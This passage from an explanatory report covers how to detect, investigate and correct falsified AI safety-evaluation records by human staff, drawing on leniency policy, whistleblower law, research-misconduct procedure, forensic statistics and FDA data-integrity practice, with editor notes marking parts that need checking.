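The offer has to cover only the first person to confess. If the grader could wait until someone else confessed and still escape punishment, she would have no reason to hurry. The formula also leaves out loyalty and conscience, and a manager who can put pressure on all four people may keep them quiet for longer than it predicts.

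### Leniency for cartels

The best evidence comes from price-fixing. In August 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first company that reported a cartel before an investigation had started. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller studied the department's cartel cases from 1985 to 2005. Discoveries rose soon after the change and later fell below their old level. The rise suggests that more members confessed, and the later fall suggests that fewer cartels formed. Miller's estimates imply that the detection rate rose by roughly 60 per cent and the formation rate fell by a similar percentage.

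Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so these estimates depend on a model of how cartels form and end. The policy also changed only once, across the whole country, so there was no comparison group. Cartel members are rivals who expect to cheat each other, whereas engineers on one team may be friends who own shares in the same company. Leniency might work better between organisations, for example if a regulator offered immunity to a developer or its auditor, whichever confessed first.

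Leniency can also encourage people to join a scheme by reducing the punishment they expect. Suppose a scheme would earn two people $150,000 each, with a 40 per cent chance of exposure and a $500,000 penalty for each. The expected punishment is $200,000, so neither should take part. If the first to confess escapes punishment, and each expects to be first half the time, the expected punishment drops to $100,000 and both should take part. Leniency then deters them only if it raises the chance of exposure above 60 per cent. The problem is smaller in larger groups, since four equally quick colluders can each expect to be first only a quarter of the time. Making the confessor hand back the bonus and refusing immunity to the ringleader would also help.

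Rewards may tempt people to invent or exaggerate fraud. An informer who is paid only after a successful case has little to gain from a baseless report, though it can still waste investigators' time. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that health care, with its larger rewards, had more frivolous suits. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that the SEC complained of frivolous award claims in its report for 2025.

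Rewards for informers may be too small to motivate AI staff. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. California's highest fine for a false statement about catastrophic risk is $1 million. The state does not pay informers 30 per cent of the fine, but if it did, the reward would be at most $300,000.

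### Where AI staff can report

| Channel | Who receives the report | Does it cover a falsified evaluation record? | Contractors and outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act | Yes, if the record leads to a false statement about catastrophic risk or hides a serious danger of that kind | Outside its protection |
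| EU AI Office reporting tool, open since November 2025 | The AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models | Yes, if the falsification breaches the EU AI Act | Within EU protection if they learned of the breach through their work |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill | Federal authorities, Congress or a supervisor | Only if it breaks a federal law on AI or hides a danger that the company failed to address | Includes independent contractors; unclear for evaluators whom someone else pays |
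| Justice Department awards | Federal prosecutors | Only as part of a crime on the department's list, such as fraud in a government contract | Eligible, unless they took part in the crime |
| SEC awards | The SEC | Yes, if the record misled investors | Eligible in most cases |
| A company's own channel | Whoever the company appoints | Usually, as a breach of company policy | Depends on the company |

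According to the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, SB 53 protects reports of violations of the act and of specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An employee who grades a hacking test should qualify, but a systems engineer who happens to see someone editing the transcripts might not. The engineer would then have to rely on California's general law against retaliation, which protects employees who report lawbreaking.

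The EU tool lets people report anonymously and exchange messages with the AI Office. For its first eight months it offered confidentiality but no specific legal protection, because the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Those rules are broader than California's and cover contractors, suppliers and former staff. But an engineer dismissed by a San Francisco company may have trouble enforcing European employment rights.

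Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in early November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, a member will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses.

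Supporters of the bill say that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, but many AI dangers are legal. This gap in protection is smaller for falsified records, because lying to investors or regulators is often already illegal, but it remains large when a false score stays inside the company and misleads only the executives who approve a release.

The Justice Department's programme pays informers a share of the assets it seizes but, according to Debevoise, excludes anyone involved in the crime. It therefore rewards an uninvolved colleague who saw grades being changed but gives the grader who changed them no reason to confess, and she would need a separate deal with prosecutors. The company gets better terms, because prosecutors will presume against charging it if it reports itself within 120 days of an employee's internal complaint and meets the department's other conditions,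 even if the employee reached them first. Debevoise warns that this encourages employees and companies to race each other to the department. The SEC pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, but its awards fell steeply in 2025, to $60 million.

Most insiders seem to report to their own company first. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has published six cases with named insiders, and in four of them the insider complained internally before going to regulators or the public. AIWI takes this as a sign that internal channels often fail. Its sample can't show how often they fail, because complaints that companies resolve quietly would never appear in it. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side.

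### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company had been looking for the source of a news article about the design of its Astra model. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach.

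Korbak, Balesni and Wang all deny ever sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. Korbak was the company's technical contact for the outside investigation. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, he says OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt, and says he had permission to speak to him. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She had opened it by mistake and reported it at once, and had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access.

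OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for this use, that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox itself. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Staff were told in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations on outside evaluation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

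OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three employees mishandled, and the employees say they never received a written explanation. The company may have fair reasons not to publish one, since it would have to describe the secrets it was protecting, but it could still show the evidence to a neutral reviewer. The reviewer should ask whether other employees who used Signal in the same way kept their jobs, because a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively. The deleted messages might have proved a leak or cleared the people under suspicion.

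*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November. They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach.

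California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over how the company controls its agents. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has tested that claim yet. If it is true, even an official with subpoena power may depend on insiders to learn what to ask for.

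### What a dismissal may do to the next report

In another dispute, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in June 2026. He alleges that his supervisor rejected his proposals for safety measures on the chatbot Grok and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded. Kim's claims are unproven and, like the OpenAI dispute, don't centre on a falsified record.

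Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on" (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Koch et al. (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that companies under a voluntary regime will share only what suits them. Koch campaigns for whistleblowers, and the researchers are a party to the dispute.

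The fear is still plausible, and the formula shows why it could spread. Suppose a widely reported dismissal doubles the expected cost of reporting in the earlier example, from $100,000 to $200,000, and each colluder now believes that each of the others has only a 2 per cent chance of reporting. The reward needed to make someone report rises from about $179,000 to $321,000. Part of that increase comes from the belief that the others have become less likely to report.

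Nobody has yet shown that this happened at OpenAI or xAI. A company could look for it by comparing the number of internal reports before and after a dismissal, the share that are anonymous, and the answers to an anonymous survey run by outsiders. The number of reports alone is not enough evidence, since it also falls when there is less to report.

### Designing the channel

A report about a falsified evaluation must not go to the head of evaluations, or to anyone else who might have taken part. To find the collusion threshold, an investigator maps who can write, approve and contradict each record, and the same map shows who should not receive reports about that record. If each report goes to two people with different managers, one of them not a company executive, colluders have to win over both to suppress it. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to brief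 their directors on its reports, except any director whom a report accuses.

Anonymous reporters need a way to answer investigators' questions. A tip such as "the hacking score is wrong" gives an investigator little to work with. If the reporter can log in to a mailbox with a code, the investigator can ask which run and file the tip refers to and who else was there. The mailbox should work from a personal device, because an employer can trace activity on its own network. AIWI's summary of anonymous disclosures includes a claim that OpenAI built a tool to identify which employees had access to information that was leaked.

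In a small team, the content of a report can identify its author. If only four people knew about a second evaluation run and an investigator asks about it, the other three will know that one of the group has talked. The investigator can instead ask for the records of every run that month. Debevoise advises investigators who learn the reporter's identity to keep it to themselves.

Where possible, the reporter should describe the evidence and leave the files where they are. An auditor will need only a run number, a time and a file name if an outside party already holds the hashes, and the reporter avoids a dispute over stolen documents. The investigator should copy and lock the relevant records before interviewing anyone. She should also log when the report arrived and store a hash of it outside the company, so that nobody can later deny having received it. She should treat the report as a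 reason to investigate, and test it against the records as carefully as she would test the developer's account.

Debevoise also suggests using outside lawyers, partly because they can strengthen a company's claim to keep an investigation confidential. That is sensible for the company, but it could prevent an auditor or regulator from reading the findings.

Auditors should receive reports directly, through a mailbox that the developer can't open. Each employee needs written permission to use it and a list of what they may and may not discuss. Korbak has asked for clear rules of this kind. Anthropic adopted some in October 2026, when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. An exception like this protects real secrets, but somebody could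 also use it to hide a false record. If an employee says that the evidence falls into a forbidden category, a reviewer accepted by both sides should be able to examine it.

<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the researcher supplied no pages on Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), Nathan Miller (2009), leniency theory, the text of SB 53, the EU AI Office tool and its dates, the Justice Department's list of crimes, SEC eligibility or companies' channel policies. Those passages rest on general knowledge and need checking, especially the percentages from Dyck and colleagues (and their base), Miller's estimates of about 60 per cent, who counts as a covered employee under SB 53, and whether the EU's 2026 amendments left the whistleblower date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. The filing date of California's suit comes from the researcher's note. Whether OpenAI answered the House Democrats by 13 November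 was not established. The Miller cited here is not the Miller (2024) of the section on regular results. -->

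## Moving from a suspicion to a finding

A tip or an odd pattern in the numbers gives an investigator a reason to look at a record. She then has to establish whether the record is false, who knew, and whether they acted together. If she starts badly, she may alert people who could destroy the evidence or accuse someone who did nothing wrong.

Universities have dealt with this problem for decades, because scientists sometimes invent data. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets out a revised procedure for institutions that receive federal health research money. HHS's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees the process, which applies to allegations that institutions have received since 1 January 2026. It doesn't normally bind an AI developer that tests its own models, but a developer could adopt most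 of it.

### The order of work

The investigator secures the records before anyone involved hears of the suspicion. Whenever possible, an institution under the HHS rule must do this before or when it notifies the accused person. Copies are acceptable if their value as evidence is about equal to that of the originals. At the imaginary developer, she would copy the transcripts, the grade tables with their edit histories, the permission settings and the staff's messages. If a systems engineer might be involved, someone from outside has to make the copies. HHS treats destroyed records as evidence of misconduct when the institution can show that the accused person deliberately destroyed them after learning of the allegation. A transcript that disappeared months earlier is weaker evidence, since companies delete files for many reasons.

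The investigators must come from outside the group that could be involved. HHS requires them to have no unresolved personal, professional or financial conflicts, and the official who runs the process can't also make the final decision. If an investigator suspects collusion, the map of who can write, approve and contradict the record shows whom to exclude, along with any manager who could pressure them.

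Technical advisers need the same independence. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) wrote *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, guidance for the Royal Statistical Society's forensic section on investigating nurses and doctors after a run of deaths. They warn that hospital administrators may find it easier to suspect one "bad apple" than to admit that their own staffing decisions caused deaths. A head of evaluations might likewise find it easier to suspect a grader of dishonesty than to admit that the harness is faulty.

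Before gathering more evidence, the investigator writes down every explanation she can think of and what she would expect to find if each were true. Suppose the developer's first grades showed 23 passes in the hacking test, but the published score is 19.

| Explanation | What she should find |
|---|---|
| A new version of the grading script applied a stricter rule | Running both versions on the stored transcripts reproduces both sets of grades |
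| The grader misread the pass condition | The same misreading in her other work, including cases where it hurt the developer |
| One person altered the grades and deceived the rest | Edits from one account, and colleagues who relied on the altered table |
| Two people altered the record together | Matching edits to grades and transcripts from two accounts, or messages about them |

She has to keep adding to this list. After a cluster of deaths on a newborn ward in Toronto, suspicion fell on a nurse. As Green and colleagues recount, people discovered only later that new artificial latex in feeding tubes and bottles could have caused the deaths.

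The specialists who examine the evidence should know less about the case than the investigator does. For example, the person regrading the transcripts should receive the four disputed ones mixed with others, and should not be told which grades changed or whom the investigator suspects. Otherwise the suspicion can influence the new grades, and the investigator will then count it twice by treating those grades as separate evidence.

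She then interviews people one at a time. HHS requires investigators to interview each accused person, the complainant and anyone else with relevant information, including witnesses whom the accused person names. Staff must record and transcribe the interviews and number any documents shown in them. The accused person can't attend the witnesses' interviews but must receive the transcripts. In a collusion case, it makes sense to interview every suspect before releasing any transcript, so nobody can fit their story to a colleague's. Colluders who have agreed on a reason for the four changes may not have agreed on who first noticed the problem or how the others heard of it.

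Finally, the accused respond to the draft report. HHS gives them 30 days and access to the evidence behind it. The whole process is slow. According to COGR (2024), an association of research institutions, the revised rule lengthens the preliminary inquiry from 60 to 90 days and the investigation from 120 to 180.

### What one flag is worth

Suppose 1 per cent of record sets are false, and a statistical test flags 60 per cent of the false ones and 1 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 record sets, the test flags 60 of the 100 false ones and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. A flagged set therefore has a 38 per cent chance (60/159) of being false.

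The test's 1 per cent false positive rate is the chance that it flags an honest record, not the chance that a flagged record is honest. Lawyers call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy. Someone who makes this mistake may conclude that a flagged record is 99 per cent certain to be false.

The investigator now checks the cloud company's bills and finds that the processors were idle during some of the recorded runs. Suppose she would find this in 40 per cent of false record sets and 2 per cent of honest ones, so that it is 20 times likelier if the record is false. Multiplying odds combines the two findings:

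odds of falsification = 1/99 × 60 × 20 ≈ 12 to 1.

The first number is the starting odds, and 60 is the test's 60 per cent divided by its 1 per cent. Odds of 12 to 1 correspond to a probability of 92 per cent.

### Two tests on one spreadsheet

The multiplication is valid only if honest records that fail the first check are no more likely than other honest records to fail the second. A check against the cloud company's bills probably meets this condition, because a fault in the developer's grade spreadsheet doesn't affect the bills. Another test on the same spreadsheet may not, because the same fault could make an honest record fail both checks.

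Suppose the investigator follows the test of final digits with a search for repeated rows instead of checking the bills. On its own, the search flags 60 per cent of false record sets and 3 per cent of honest ones, again a ratio of 20. If the two tests were independent, only about 3 of the 99 honest sets that failed the first would fail the second. But a faulty export program that rounds some values and repeats others could make honest records fail both. If such faults caused most of the false alarms in the first test, 66 of the 99 honest sets might fail again, along with 54 of the 60 false ones. The probability of falsification would then be 54/120, or 45 per cent, only 7 percentage points higher than after the first test.

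Multiplying p-values is a worse mistake. A p-value is the chance that honest work would produce a result at least as odd as the one observed. Three p-values of 0.5 are ordinary, but their product is 0.125, and the product of 20 such values is about one in a million. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, correctly gives an unremarkable 0.66 for the three.

A criminologist made this mistake in a Dutch court at the trial of Lucia de Berk, a nurse accused of murdering patients. The criminologist multiplied three p-values, one for each hospital, and testified that so many deaths would occur on her shifts by chance only once in 342 million times. Green and colleagues report that the correct probability may have been as high as one in 25.

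A different kind of evidence can support a suspicion far more strongly than a second statistic. Colleagues of the English doctor Harold Shipman noticed that unusually many of his patients died, but the police at first found too little evidence to charge him. They later learned that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour, and that he had changed medical records to make healthy patients look ill. A court convicted him of 15 murders.

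### 190 pairs of evaluators

A company with 20 evaluators has 190 pairs to compare (20 × 19 / 2). If an investigator tests each pair for excessive agreement and flags any result that honest pairs would produce 1 per cent of the time, she should expect to flag about two honest pairs. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 85 per cent.

Incident logs have the same problem. Green and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 events fall at random over a year, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one day will have eight or more, although the chance for any particular day is below 1 per cent.

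The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate the investigator will accept by the number of comparisons. With 190 pairs to compare, she can keep the chance of any false flag to at most 5 per cent by flagging only pairs with a p-value below 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. That limit holds however the comparisons are related, but the stricter threshold makes real colluders easier to miss.

She can instead control the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged pairs that are honest. The usual method, from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with a limit of *k* × 0.05/190. She finds the last p-value within its limit, then flags that pair and every pair ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007, 0.0010 and 0.0060.

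| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00053 | 0.00026 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.00079 | 0.00026 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.00105 | 0.00026 |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.00132 | 0.00026 |

If no later pair is within its limit, this method flags four pairs and Bonferroni flags one. The 5 per cent guarantee can fail when the tests are related in certain ways, and tests of pairs that share an evaluator are related. A stricter version, which divides each limit by about 5.8 here, keeps the guarantee however the tests are related.

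Controlling the false discovery rate is a sensible way to choose whose work to regrade, because regrading an honest pair does little harm. A Bonferroni correction is safer if the result will become evidence against named people. Either way, the investigator has to count every test she ran, including those with null results. If a colleague names two evaluators before she looks at any data, she has one comparison to make instead of 190.

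### Where a starting probability could come from

The 38 per cent depended on the assumption that 1 per cent of record sets are false. Other assumed rates give very different answers from the same evidence.

| Share of record sets that are false | Probability after the flag | Probability after the flag and the bills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 55% |
| 1% | 38% | 92% |
| 10% | 87% | 99% |

Counting only known cases would underestimate how common fraud is. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the undetected part for large American companies. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest audit firms, after a scandal at its client Enron in 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors also began to examine them closely.

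The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed all of theirs, then the share of frauds that normally comes to light is the rate of exposed fraud among the other companies divided by the rate among the former clients. The best estimate of that share was 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 24 to 45. In an average year, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that was eventually exposed, so the share of large companies committing one, exposed or not, was roughly 3.4/0.33, or 10 per cent (7 to 14 per cent with the uncertainty).

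Dyck and colleagues checked the first assumption with eight measures of misconduct from before the collapse, and Andersen's clients did not look worse on any of them. The second assumption is less likely to hold. If the new auditors missed some frauds, the share that normally comes to light is even smaller than a third. The study also counts settled allegations, in which nobody proved intent. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one company in seven was committing fraud.

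No comparable figure exists for AI records, because few cases have been proven and no event has forced outsiders to re-examine many developers' records at once. The share of companies that are dishonest also can't be used as the share of records that are false. If every developer produced 100 record sets a year and one developer in ten falsified one of them, only 0.1 per cent of all record sets would be false. A regulator could produce an estimate by having outsiders recheck a random sample of records, including ones that nobody suspects.

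Until then, an investigator can work backwards. The flag and the bills together multiply the odds that the record is false by 1,200. To be 95 per cent sure that it is false, she must believe that at least 1.6 per cent of such records are false before seeing this evidence. She can state that assumption in her report and let readers judge it.

### A false record, a guilty mind and an agreement

An investigator needs separate evidence for each of three findings: that the record is false, that someone knew it was false, and that several people agreed to falsify or protect it.

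| Finding | Evidence that supports it | What may still explain that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The record is false | Transcripts show four passes that the grade table lists as failures, and no rule in the plan justifies the change | A mistake, or a faulty script |
| Someone knew | The grader opened the four transcripts, changed the grades, and gave a reason that she had already learned was wrong | She misunderstood the rule, or someone else used her account |
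| Several people agreed | Messages, a participant's testimony, or edits by two people that make sense only as parts of one plan | One deceived the other, or each gave way separately to the same pressure |

Knowledge can be hard to prove, but HHS also accepts recklessness, which it defines as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A manager who hears that the grades may be false and signs without checking could meet that definition. The finding should state whether the evidence shows knowledge or recklessness.

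HHS does not treat collusion as a separate kind of misconduct. One committee may investigate several people together, but it must write a separate report and reach a separate decision on each. This requirement is useful in a collusion case, where it is tempting to treat evidence against one person as evidence against the whole team.

The third finding is the hardest to reach. Suppose the investigator is 95 per cent sure that the record is false. If it is, she is 80 per cent sure that the grader knew, and if the grader knew, she is 60 per cent sure that the analyst had agreed to help. The probability that the grader knowingly falsified the record is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent, and the probability that the two colluded is 0.76 × 0.6, or about 46 per cent. On this evidence she could find that the grader probably falsified the record knowingly, but not that the two probably colluded.

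### How much proof is enough

A company can decide how much proof it needs for its own decisions. It might suspend someone's access to the records on a reasonable suspicion, because it can easily restore access, but require much more proof before dismissing them. For a finding of research misconduct, HHS requires a preponderance of the evidence, which means the misconduct is more likely than not. The institution must prove the misconduct, but an accused person who raises a defence must prove the defence. ORI had proposed requiring investigating committees to be unanimous to find misconduct, but it dropped the idea after objections, according to Ropes & Gray's *ORI Issues Final Changes to Research Misconduct Regulations* (2024).

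American courts usually apply the same standard to civil penalties, though some fraud claims need "clear and convincing" evidence. The official also has to prove only the conduct that the law forbids. Under California's SB 53, for example, a false statement about catastrophic risk can lead to a penalty without proof of an agreement.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of every element of the offence. For conspiracy, those elements include the agreement, and the main US federal conspiracy law also requires an act to carry it out. Prosecutors who can't prove an agreement may still be able to charge one person with making a false record.

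Courts don't turn these standards into percentages. But if a calculation gives a 92 per cent probability that a record is false, about eight in every 100 such records are genuine, and the calculation still doesn't show who falsified the others.

### The release decision while the matter is open

An investigation that takes most of a year will finish too late to inform a decision about a model due for release next month. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem after it found that eleven makers of generic drugs had submitted false data. Under FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), when a company's misconduct raises serious doubt about its data, the agency generally postpones its scientific review until it has checked them, and it does not approve the product if unresolved doubts leave the approval criteria unmet.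 It doesn't have to prove first that the data in that application are false.

If the data prove false, FDA ordinarily rejects the application even if the company offers replacements. The company has to submit a new application that identifies the false parts, and its chief executive or an equivalent official should certify it. FDA also expects the company to remove everyone who may have been involved from authority over such matters. Outside consultants should join the company's internal review, and FDA should receive their reports at the same time as the company. FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* names the firms whose applications are on hold or whose approvals it is withdrawing.

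The policy allows for urgent cases. The trade publication Pink Sheet reports that FDA said it can review an application while checking the data, and that it won't slow the review of potentially life-saving treatments.

An AI developer could treat a disputed score as missing and ask whether the remaining evidence justifies release. For the hacking test, it would assume the model had solved at least 20 tasks and apply the extra safeguards while an outside team reran the test. A 38 per cent chance that the score is false is far too low to justify disciplining anyone, but it is a good reason not to rely on the score. If the model is already on sale, the developer can add the safeguards immediately.

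The executives who want to release an AI model may also decide whether its records are in doubt. A drug company, by contrast, needs FDA approval to sell a new drug. Someone outside the AI release team, such as a board committee, should be able to declare a record under review.

### When the accusation is wrong

Police arrested Lucia de Berk, an innocent nurse, in 2001. She received a life sentence, and a court cleared her only in 2010 (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021, *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*). Gossip about her difficult childhood and striking personality had already made her a suspect when a child in her care died. Hospital officials then labelled earlier deaths on her shifts as suspicious.

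Green and colleagues cite evidence that one nurse had more deaths on her shifts partly because she was a better nurse than many of her colleagues. Someone who arrives early, leaves late and checks on patients often will be present when more of them die. An AI company could likewise wrongly suspect an engineer who logs every near miss, because her shifts will appear to have the most incidents. A grader who gets the hardest transcripts because she is the best at the job will also have more errors.

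HHS limits who may learn the names of the accused, the complainant and the witnesses until the institution makes a final finding of misconduct. If the institution finds none, it must make reasonable efforts to restore the accused person's reputation if she asks. An AI developer could do this by writing to everyone it interviewed, restoring her access and paying any bonus it withheld. It also has to protect colleagues who raised the suspicion in good faith but were mistaken.

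### Correcting the published record

A developer that has established a score is false can correct it before it knows who was responsible. HHS's confidentiality rules don't prevent an institution from acknowledging that published data may be unreliable. A report that recommends a finding of misconduct must also identify any publications that need correction or retraction.

To correct a system card, the developer should publish a dated notice with the old score, the corrected one, the reason for the change and the name of whoever reran the test. If the developer replaced the file without a notice, readers could not tell which version a regulator had relied on. The notice should also list the decisions based on the old score, and the developer should send it directly to the regulators, customers and insurers who received that score. In an append-only log, the correction is a new entry that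 refers to the old one.

The first false record found may not be the only one, as investigators learned at Sellafield. People who have been caught have a reason to confess only to what the investigator already knows. HHS requires a written, signed admission that specifies which records are false, and the institution must explain how it established that the admission covers everything. An AI developer should have outsiders recheck a sample of the same people's earlier work before it announces that the problem is limited to one test.

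Later documents can repeat a false score. HHS's rule generally covers only misconduct from the previous six years, but it can also cover an older case if the person has since cited or reused the false data for their own benefit. If next year's system card compares a new model's score with the old score of 19, the developer has published the false score again and needs to correct that document too.

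<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the researcher supplied no pages on forensic audit procedures, on the Bonferroni correction, false discovery rates and Fisher's method, or on the standards of proof for civil penalties and criminal charges. Those passages rest on general knowledge and calculation; a lawyer should check the standards of proof and the reading of SB 53. Nobody searched specifically for an estimate of how many AI records are false, so the statement that none exists needs checking. Pink Sheet's article is undated in the excerpt. -->
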